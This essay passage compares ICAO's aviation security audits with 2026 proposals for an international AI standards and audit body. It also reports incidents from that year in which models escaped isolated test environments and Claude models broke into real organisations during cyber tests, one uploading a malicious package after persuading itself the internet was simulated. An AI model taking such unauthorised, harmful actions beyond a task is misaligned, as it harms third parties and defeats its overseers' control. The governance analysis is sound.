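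The aftermath is just as hard to interpret. Russia suspended flights to Egypt, and Britain suspended flights to Sharm el-Sheikh. Both countries sent experts to examine Egyptian airports, and the loss of tourists gave Egypt a strong reason to spend money on security. ICAO audited Egypt again in 2022, but Russian and British pressure may have caused most of any improvement that audit found.

Neither a single bombing nor a year without one is enough to judge whether the audits have worked, because even a very effective programme would not stop every attack, and nobody can count the would-be attackers who were deterred.

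### The comparison with aviation safety

ICAO does claim that its older safety audits have saved lives. In its 2025 report, it compares the number of fatal accidents each year with an estimate of how many would have happened if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest level between 1975 and 1999. The estimate keeps rising because traffic has grown so much, while the actual number has fallen. ICAO attributes the difference to several efforts since the late 1990s, including the audits.

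The calculation implausibly assumes that flying would have become no safer after 1999 without these efforts, although using the lowest earlier rate makes the estimate look cautious. Flying had been getting safer for decades as manufacturers built more reliable engines and airlines fitted better warning systems. If that trend had continued, much of the gap would have appeared without any audits.

Safety researchers can do better than this, because the results for individual states are public. They could test whether accident rates fell faster in states whose audit scores rose than in other states. Following the same states over time would be more convincing than comparing rich states with poor ones, since a rich state usually has both a better-funded regulator and newer aircraft. Even then, a state's score and safety might both have improved because its government started taking aviation seriously,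 rather than because ICAO audited it.

A clear benefit from ICAO's safety audits would make a benefit from its security audits more likely, because both programmes try to build competent national authorities. But attackers respond to improvements, unlike causes of accidents such as ice and worn engine parts. If security improves at nine airports out of ten, an attacker may go to the tenth, whereas safety improvements at nine airports should reduce accidents there.

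### What a convincing test would need

ICAO aims to audit every state, so there is no group of similar unaudited states for comparison. The few it has missed are often at war or have very little aviation, which makes them poor comparisons. Any fall in attacks could also be due to other changes after 2001. Airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors, governments shared more intelligence, and American and European inspectors visited more foreign airports.

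Attacks are also so rare, and their number varies so much by chance, that even a large improvement would be hard to detect. If audits reduced the average number of serious attacks on airliners from two a year to one and a half, researchers would need more than 50 years of records both before and after the change to be reasonably sure it was real. Governments also fail to report attacks, so if audits make states report more honestly, the recorded number could rise while the true number falls.

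A practical study would therefore measure how well airports detect weapons instead of counting attacks. Independent inspectors could run the same unannounced covert tests in a sample of states before an audit and again two years later. For comparison, they would run the tests at the same times in similar states still waiting for an audit.

The order of the audits would need to be partly random. If ICAO audited the worst states first, they might improve simply because they had the most room to improve, and states that postponed an audit might differ from those that accepted it. Some states have to wait anyway, so ICAO could draw lots among those with similar risk scores without delaying an urgent audit.

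Older records might allow a cheaper study. The American assessments of foreign airports began long before ICAO's audits, and ICAO took about five years to audit its members for the first time. A researcher could check whether the American results for each state improved soon after its first ICAO audit, compared with results for states that ICAO had not yet audited. Either study would need governments to share confidential data with researchers, who could publish the overall result without naming any state or airport.

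## Proposals for an AI body that sets standards and audits states

Researchers have taken ICAO as a model for governing artificial intelligence, despite thin evidence on results. The most detailed plan, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, not companies or individual AI models. Its members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified states. Trager and colleagues call this approach *jurisdictional certification*. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which would have to follow the resulting rules.

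The plan covers frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety, but excludes systems that governments build for military or intelligence use. A state cannot protect itself from dangerous models by regulating only its own companies, because people can use foreign models over the internet and thieves can copy them.

### How the IAIO would work

Trager and colleagues describe a sequence of steps:

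1. States with advanced AI industries set up regulators at home and help other states do the same.
2. A group of states founds the IAIO, which may start small and admit others later.
3. The IAIO works with national regulators and companies to write minimum standards.
4. It examines each state's laws, and the state's ability to enforce them, and certifies the states that meet the standards.
5. Participating states ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also refuse to export specialised chips and AI models to those states.

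The import ban could extend to products that contain no AI. If a carmaker designed its engines with the help of a model that another company had trained in an uncertified state, participating states could refuse the cars. In aviation, by contrast, a government usually keeps out only the flights or cargo it is worried about.

One option is for the IAIO to require every state to write the trade bans into its own law before receiving a certificate. Governments often hesitate to punish a state that breaks an agreement, because each would rather leave it to others. Bans already in law would apply automatically, and lifting them would take political effort. According to the proposal, this version would be harder to launch, and the departure of a few large markets could unravel it. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, the summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, instead makes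 the import ban one of the standards a state must meet and leaves only the export ban optional. It also suggests that agreement among "just a few major players" would be enough to begin.

The IAIO could leave states free to choose how they regulate, but the 2023 report sketches one possible set of standards, under which each state would license three things:

- **Models** whose training takes more than a set amount of computation. The example given is 10^24 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer would tell the regulator in advance about the data, hardware and training method, and the developer or a third party would evaluate the risks.
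- **Companies** that train models above a certain size. They would have to show that their systems were secure and that they had followed the rules in the past.
- **Data centres** with more than, for example, 1,000 high-end chips. They could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies, and would report customers who were training frontier models.

The computing threshold would have to change over time, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computation.

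A national regulator would therefore check the companies, and the IAIO would check the regulator. Aviation security divides the work in much the same way. However, a state too small or poor to maintain its own AI regulator could also ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its territory directly, a service ICAO does not offer. The state itself would still have to impose any penalties.

### What the plan takes from aviation, shipping and finance

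Trager and colleagues borrow from ICAO the ideas of minimum standards, audits of each state's oversight, help for states that fall short, and enforcement by other governments. Their main example comes from aviation safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines under its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme if the country's oversight does not meet ICAO's standards.

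The paper says ICAO publishes each state's level of compliance, which is true of its safety audits but not its security audits. The paper mentions security only briefly. It loosely compares the IAIO's certification to American inspections of foreign airports, and cites Britain's 2015 suspension of flights to Sharm el-Sheikh as a decision one government made within an international framework.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, audits states but cannot punish them. If a state falls out of compliance with important standards, other countries can detain its ships or turn them away. Ships from compliant states may also face inspections and delays if they have dealt with the non-compliant state's ports. The plan gives the IAIO a similar role as a clearing house, supplying information for governments to act on. The plan also uses shipping as a precedent for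 requiring states to put enforcement into domestic law.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its evaluators check whether a country has the right laws, and use 11 "immediate outcomes" to judge whether those laws work. The IAIO would probably assess AI regulators in a similar way. The FATF puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, which is closer to granting or refusing a certificate than ICAO's audit scores are.

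### Who would control the IAIO and what it would know

Powerful states broadly agree about aviation, but their interests in AI differ more. A government could use the IAIO's monitoring to learn how a rival's best companies build their models, just as some states are believed to have gained nuclear secrets through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This risk is a large part of the reason for certifying states rather than companies. If national regulators inspect the most advanced companies, foreign officials don't need to.

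The IAIO might still need secret information to write good standards. For example, it could not set a sensible computing threshold without knowing roughly how efficient the newest algorithms were. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing the IAEA's methods for handling intelligence, such as non-disclosure agreements and private briefings for the director general and a few staff. The IAIO could also consider a standard that a state recommended without a full technical explanation, although other states might find it less convincing. Trager and colleagues expect these methods to reduce the problem but not solve it.

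Other governments would need to know whether a state held a certificate, since their import rules would depend on it. The plan leaves open how much of the underlying assessment they would see.

The paper also leaves the IAIO's legal form open. It could be a UN agency like ICAO or a partnership between governments and private bodies, but the paper's outline makes it an independent non-profit organisation. According to the paper, the IAIO would not need a treaty to give it special powers, because states would enforce its standards through their own trade laws. Unlike the ICAO Council, its board could reserve places for the states with the most advanced industries, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. Other states and experts from outside government could also have places. The paper called for a global summit to start the process, with agreement on the structure within six months.

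### OpenAI's proposals in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI backed a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the Financial Times proposing a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Altman's forum would reward compliance with access to AI, whereas the IAIO's export bans would penalise non-compliance by cutting off access.

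OpenAI's September proposal is more modest. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on the 21st, calls for a mechanism to develop national and international standards that complement each other, and for common ways of measuring AI and reporting incidents. OpenAI is particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of developing their successors.

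Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes how this would work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would lead the standard-setting along with national industry bodies. It would build on a network of AI safety institutes in ten other countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Kenya. The standards could cover:

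- how to measure progress towards self-improving AI, and how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company;
- which automated research should trigger an immediate review by a human;
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity.

An OpenAI official told Curi (2026) that the company wanted standards for incidents in test settings before release as well as in the real world (*Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*).

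OpenAI said that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". National governments would decide whether and how to put them into law. The standards would therefore be closer in legal force to ICAO's Recommended Practices than to its Standards.

Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), had announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements at home, based on what models can do.

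OpenAI has since proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (1 December 2026). The limits would rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety grew. Before exceeding each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not set the threshold or explained how a developer would pass. It argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and that common rules would show each developer what the others had to do.

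### The leaders' call and the Paris Declaration

On the same day as OpenAI's September proposal, a group of political leaders issued a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Finnish copy lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The statement remained open to others, and the next day The Hague Insider counted 21 countries in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026). The United States and China were not among them.

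The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They do not specify whether the institution would verify what states, companies or models do.

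Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, made similar demands. They led the work on safe AI at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought together 170 countries in Geneva that July. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they call for independent tests before release against agreed capability thresholds. They also want the UN to draw up a common safety baseline from existing codes and technical standards, so that governments would not have to start again. Each country would still choose its own priorities.

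The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. Altman told its members that OpenAI would slow down and called for national and international standards for frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

Nine governments and nine companies signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) in Paris on 9 November. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta.

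The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and set up a public repository. Companies are to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Developers also promise to build in ways to shut their models down, including during training and internal use.

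Much of the declaration is less firm. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will consider whether a mechanism for cooperating on serious incidents would help. The declaration sets no penalty for breaking a promise and creates no body to check whether governments supervise their companies properly.

### The United States and China

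OpenAI's plan depends on American leadership, but the United States signed neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration. It has dealt with China directly. Curi reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in September under which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. This arrangement could warn both governments of danger without common standards or audits.

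In July 2025, China proposed an international body called the World AI Cooperation Organization. *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) sets out a design for it. The author, Jianyun Huang, is a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China and not the Huang who wrote about ICAO's legal powers. Jianyun Huang's design may differ from what the Chinese government wants.

In this version, states would first agree on a framework treaty and then add obligations through protocols as they reached consensus. The organisation would set binding standards for high-risk civilian AI, monitor compliance and settle disputes. Expert committees would prepare the standards. A separate council would give governments, developers and the communities that AI affects an equal voice.

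Jianyun Huang emphasizes sharing the technology more than Trager and colleagues do. Advanced states would pay into a fund for transferring it, and members would run a common pool of computing power. Poorer states would then have a reason to join besides the fear of losing trade.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create their own AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines them and can fine or expel them.

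FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Some American experts had expected a similar body for AI, with official backing. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on one. Stan, citing The Information, reports that the companies wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft White House executive order did not win enough support within the administration. The companies then planned to go ahead without the government.

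The companies tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The reports do not explain what it could do to a company that broke its rules. Because its members would be companies, it would not judge whether a state regulated AI well.

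### How the proposals compare

The table sets the main proposals beside ICAO's security audits.

| Proposal | Who sets the standards | Who or what is checked | Who sees the results | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO security audits | Governments on the ICAO Council | States | The audited state in full; other governments in summary | Help, pressure, and possible action by other governments |
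| IAIO (Trager and colleagues) | The IAIO, with regulators and companies | States; companies if a state asks | Other states learn who is certified | Loss of certificate and of trade |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A US-led network of national institutes and industry bodies | AI research and incidents at companies | Not specified in press accounts | Each government decides |
| Leaders' call | Governments, and possibly a new institution | Companies and their models; possibly states | Governments share incident reports | Not specified |
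| Paris Declaration | National authorities, using a common framework | Companies and their models | The public, for non-sensitive findings | Left to national law |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (Jianyun Huang's design) | A treaty body with expert committees | States' compliance | Not specified | Dispute settlement and enforcement, without details |
| Industry body | AI companies | Companies and their models | Not specified in press accounts | Not specified in press accounts |

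Trager and colleagues and Jianyun Huang cite ICAO. According to Constantin, OpenAI pointed to aviation and financial stability as fields where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority. The leaders' call and the Paris Declaration do not mention ICAO or aviation. They resemble ICAO's system only in their common standards and incident reporting. The industry body's model comes from finance.

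The two plans that cite ICAO draw on different parts of its work. Trager and colleagues rely mainly on the safety audits. Jianyun Huang argues that states follow ICAO's standards largely because Article 38 requires them to give notice when they deviate, although many have failed to give it.

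## Which parts of the aviation model would work for AI

The case for building an AI body like ICAO depends on six premises:

1. States can agree on minimum safeguards for frontier AI.
2. They can write those safeguards so that an auditor can check them.
3. Auditing governments catches bad practice in companies.
4. States will admit auditors and share the findings.
5. Other states have something to withhold from a state that does badly.
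6. The standards can keep pace with the danger.

The third of these matters more than the fifth. If the third is false, there is little point in auditing states at all, but the body could still help states that want to improve if the fifth is false.

### Agreeing on minimum safeguards

Governments have agreed on 95 security Standards for aviation, and the ICAO Council unanimously adopted even the disputed rule on domestic flights. Agreement was easier because most governments already belonged to ICAO by 1974, and the Chicago Convention allowed the Council to add a subject that the treaty's drafters had not foreseen.

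No AI organisation has membership on that scale. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. But one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is an AI-written summary of break-ins by Anthropic's models. It carries a notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

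Trager and colleagues expect powerful states and powerful AI companies to want different rules, and warn that disputes over who controls a new body could paralyse it. The industry's concentration in a few countries adds to the difficulty. According to figures they reproduce, private investment in AI in 2022 was about $47 billion in the United States and $13 billion in China, with the United Kingdom third at $4 billion. Standards that the American and Chinese governments reject will not cover most of the important companies. Neither government signed the leaders' call or the Paris Declaration.

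American politics is another obstacle. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) notes that President Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Since a Supreme Court decision in June, almost every federal agency answers to the White House, so a new president could immediately reverse an American AI regulator's policy.

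Gadinis suggests learning from accounting instead. In 1973, professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards. The American securities regulator refused to recognise the standards unless the committee changed, and in 2001 the committee became a board independent of the industry that paid for it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The United States never adopted them, but its own board has much the same design.

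Common standards can spread without a treaty or American membership, as they did in accounting, though it took 28 years to get from the first committee to the independent board. For AI, a short list of safeguards that governments can adopt without giving up much is more realistic than a full code. No government gains when a model accidentally breaks into a company during a test, so rules for isolating such tests would be a sensible place to start.

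### Writing safeguards that an auditor can check

ICAO's auditors can check 93 of the 95 Standards with a list of questions that states see in advance, but AI has nothing similar. Since January, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 15 days, and in September it registered independent inspectors. Gadinis asks what they should inspect against, because there is no written standard that every company must meet.

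Writing a standard for AI is difficult partly because nobody can yet measure some of the most important risks well, such as how far AI systems are speeding up the development of their successors. In May, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument about this risk and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the results were weak evidence because of the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions.

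METR later published its own measurement in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a Standard required extra safeguards once progress had doubled in speed, an auditor could not tell from this evidence whether the company had reached the limit.

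Aviation mostly avoids the same problem because ICAO checks how a state trains and tests its screeners, rather than how many bombs they would miss. An AI auditor could likewise check whether a company isolated its test machines, whether an outside evaluator examined a model before release, and whether the company answered the evaluator's criticisms. Passing these checks would not prove that the model was safe, but states can write checkable standards for how companies work even while they cannot write good ones for a model's capabilities or dangers.

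### Auditing governments to catch bad practice in companies

ICAO's auditors examine governments, yet what they saw on visits led states to deal with 17 serious failures from 2022 to 2024 before other governments heard of them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge, however, that much of aviation's safety comes from national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports working together, rather than directly from ICAO. Auditing a country's AI regulator would achieve little if the regulator hardly inspected anyone.

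Several break-ins in 2026 provide a good test of the aviation model. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In response, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

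The tests came from a contractor called Irregular. In each one, a model had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected.

In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. The model attacked the real company, extracted login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. In another, a model uploaded a malicious package to the public registry from which programmers download Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application.

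The two victims that Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while collecting records for METR. A Meta model then broke into another company, and Irregular said the cause was the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

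Suppose auditors had visited the United States early in 2026 to examine its oversight of AI, as ICAO examines oversight of airports. They would have asked:

- whether any law required developers to isolate dangerous tests;
- whether a regulator approved or inspected the contractors who built them;
- whether inspectors had the right to enter a test facility and read its logs;
- whether companies had to report break-ins, and to whom.

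The auditors would probably have marked most of these questions unsatisfactory. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). California's reporting rule would have earned some credit, but a company cannot report a break-in it has not noticed.

This verdict would have been correct and useful, because it would have explained why nobody from outside had checked Irregular's network. But the auditors would almost certainly have missed the open connection itself. Reading samples of test records would hardly have helped, because only six of the 141,006 runs were involved in the three incidents, and a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of them. A national inspector who tried to open a public website from one of the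 affected machines would probably have found the fault in minutes. An audit of states can establish whether a country has such inspectors and whether they run such tests.

The OpenAI case is harder, because an inspector looking for an open connection would have found none. The models got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. Auditors could have asked whether the regulator required live monitoring of test runs, which Anthropic lists among the measures that might have prevented its own incidents. But they could not have judged whether the isolation would hold against a model more capable than its builders expected.

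The UK AI Security Institute tested a Claude model in a similar exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. Because the institute is part of the government, an audit of the British state would have examined that practice directly. But an international standard written a year earlier might well have permitted internet access, and the auditors would then have marked the institute satisfactory.

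Better oversight would not have explained the models' own behaviour either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The model that uploaded the malicious package first reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Auditors of a government could check only whether its regulator made companies look for such faults.

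The third premise is therefore partly true. An audit of governments can reveal a lack of inspections, but someone else has to catch bad practice. Aviation has to rely on auditing governments because no international body could inspect every airport. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers in a few countries, and an international body could easily afford to inspect them all. The best reason to audit states instead is that companies and governments want to keep their secrets from foreign inspectors.

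### Admitting auditors and sharing findings

By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 188 of its 193 members, but it shows other governments only a summary of its findings. Trager and colleagues worry that some states would use AI monitoring to learn how a rival's companies build their models. METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outsider with good access can learn a lot but may be able to share little of it.

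METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment for 11 weeks, until late October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use (Bot Mutiny). This came to roughly 140 person-days on one question at one company. A typical ICAO audit of a whole country in 2004 took 32 person-days, with four people working for eight days.

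METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR could publish this conclusion freely. But the agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

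This is more open than ICAO's security audits in one respect, because the public learned the verdict on a named company. But the secrecy does more damage here. If ICAO tells a government that another country scored low on quality control, that government can act without seeing the details. At Anthropic, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Without seeing that evidence, readers cannot tell whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

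The access was still useful because it let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it still thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

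Anthropic also chose to give METR access. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and gave it non-public evidence. METR wrote each company a private report. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over its public report. These precedents are encouraging, but they were voluntary, like the security evaluations that ICAO offered before 2001, so a company that expects a bad result can decline.

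An international body would find it even harder to get access. ICAO borrows its auditors from national governments, and an AI company would have good reason to fear an inspector from a rival government. Secrecy also matters for longer in AI. A report on a hole in an airport's fence is of little use to an attacker once the hole is repaired, but a training method remains valuable to competitors until they discover it or something better.

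It would be best to have the company's own government read the full evidence, and have international auditors check that it had done so and had the staff to understand it. Officials can confirm that the regulator has read the unredacted report without revealing any trade secrets. In the United States, the government would first have to ask for the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator accepts the redactions because they allowed the assessment to be published, but suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest.

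Dividing the work this way protects secrets but relies on the home government's honesty. Few governments want their own flights to be bombed, but one that believes its companies are winning an AI race may be tempted to interpret the evidence in their favor to avoid slowing them down. International auditors who never see the evidence would have trouble noticing this.

### Having something to withhold

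The Philippines satisfied American inspectors within eight months of a public warning about Manila's airport, because it stood to lose visitors and flights. Trager and colleagues want to put the same pressure on states over AI by closing markets to products from uncertified states. They cite a 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that agreements with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended economic and social effects.

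A bomb loaded at a badly run airport threatens another country mainly when an aircraft flies there, so a government that stops the flights removes most of the danger. The comparison with aviation fails here because AI can harm a country that has not let it in. Trager and colleagues themselves give the examples of propaganda and fraudulent emails aimed at people in any country, and of biological agents designed with AI in one place and released in another. The organisations that Claude broke into in 2026 had not bought anything from Anthropic, and the models involved were undergoing tests and were not on sale to them.

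A government could also struggle to close its market, because software arrives over the internet rather than through customs. Trager and colleagues accept that trade controls would have to evolve. It would be even harder to prove that a foreign manufacturer had used an uncertified model to help design an engine.

These objections show that, unlike a flight ban, a trade ban would not protect the country that imposed it. It could still put pressure on developers, who spend heavily on their models and need paying customers, so most would want access to rich markets. The pressure would be much weaker on American and Chinese companies, which have very large markets at home, and weakest on a government that wanted the models for its own use.

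A milder penalty might be more credible. The International Electrotechnical Commission runs a worldwide system for testing electrical goods, in which testing bodies review one another and countries may not repeat a test that another member has already done. Governments could similarly accept each other's AI safety tests, as some now accept each other's passenger screening under one-stop security. If a state's oversight fell short, its partners would stop recognising its tests, and its companies would have to be tested separately in every market.

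Requiring repeat testing would cost the importing country much less than banning cars or software, so other governments could believe the threat. It would also fit the offence, because other countries would stop trusting a state's tests when those tests were no longer trustworthy. But repeat testing is only an inconvenience and would not stop a government that had decided to take the risk.

### Keeping pace with the danger

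After the attacks of September 2001, the ICAO Council rewrote much of Annex 17 in less than three months, which shows that governments can move quickly when they are frightened. But AI changes faster than aviation.

METR measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, by the time that skilled humans need for them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the horizon after *m* months will have grown by this factor:

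growth = 2^(*m* ÷ 3.6)

The table applies the formula to some of ICAO's own intervals.

| Interval in aviation security | Months | Growth in AI task length |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 to adoption of Amendment 10 | 2.9 | 1.7 times |
| The same attacks to the date Amendment 10 applied | 9.7 | about 6 times |
| The expert panel's proposal to the date Amendment 18 applied | 17.5 | about 29 times |
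| Usual time from first proposal of a provision to adoption | 24 | about 100 times |
| Shortest planned interval between audits of a state | 36 | about 1,000 times |

Public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If governments took as long as they did over Amendment 10, rules written for 27-hour tasks would apply to models that could do about 175 hours of work, or more than four working weeks. At the pace of Amendment 18, those models could do almost 800 hours of work, or nearly five months of full-time work. These estimates are sensitive to the doubling time. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow about 5-fold over the first period and 21-fold over the second.

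A model that can do tasks six times as long is not six times as dangerous. The figures also come mainly from tasks whose answers a computer can check, and progress is slower where success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Standards for risks that depend on good judgement might therefore last longer than the table implies. This is less likely for hacking, since a break-in either works or fails, and models should improve quickly at tasks like that.

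AI standards are more likely to last if they don't depend on how capable models are. If a rule required special supervision once a model could do 100 hours of work, it would apply to almost no models when governments drafted it and perhaps to every leading model when it came into force. A requirement to check every route to the internet before a test begins would be as useful for a model that can do 1,000 hours of work as for one that can do one hour. Annex 17 has lasted since 1974 partly because most of its Standards require precautions that remain useful as technology changes.

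Standards for procedures also become outdated, though more slowly than standards for capabilities. The British institute's practice of allowing internet access during tests became unacceptable as soon as a model misused it. People used to read test records themselves. When Anthropic widened its search for break-ins, it had to search about 481 million records, and it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out. A standard that required a human to read every record would now be impossible to follow. Isolating a test environment was a sound procedure for years, but OpenAI's models showed that it can fail once a model is good enough at finding flaws.

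Drafters usually make a rule last by wording it vaguely, but "appropriate" isolation is harder to check than a list of specific requirements. The sixth premise therefore conflicts with the second. ICAO manages this by keeping its Standards general and putting the detail in manuals and audit questions, which it can revise without a vote of the Council. An AI body could do the same. Its Standards might require each regulator to review its technical limits every three months and whenever a company developed a markedly more capable model. An auditor could then check when the regulator last reviewed its limits and what it changed.

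A private standards body could move faster than governments. Trager and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which manages internet domain names. It does parts of its job well but is constantly criticised for lacking legitimate oversight. Since a few companies hold much of the technical knowledge in AI, they would probably also dominate a fast private body. Governments could let such a body draft the technical details and keep the power to reject them.

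Audits would also have to be more frequent. Three years between audits is far too long for a country with a leading AI company, but only a few countries have one. At ICAO's present rate of 28 audits a year, an AI body could audit the five most important states annually and have 23 audits left for the others.

Warnings come closest of anything in the ICAO system to keeping pace with AI. ICAO tells other governments of an unresolved Significant Security Concern about a month after the audit. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by only about a fifth in that month. But the month starts only when somebody discovers the problem, and Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August.
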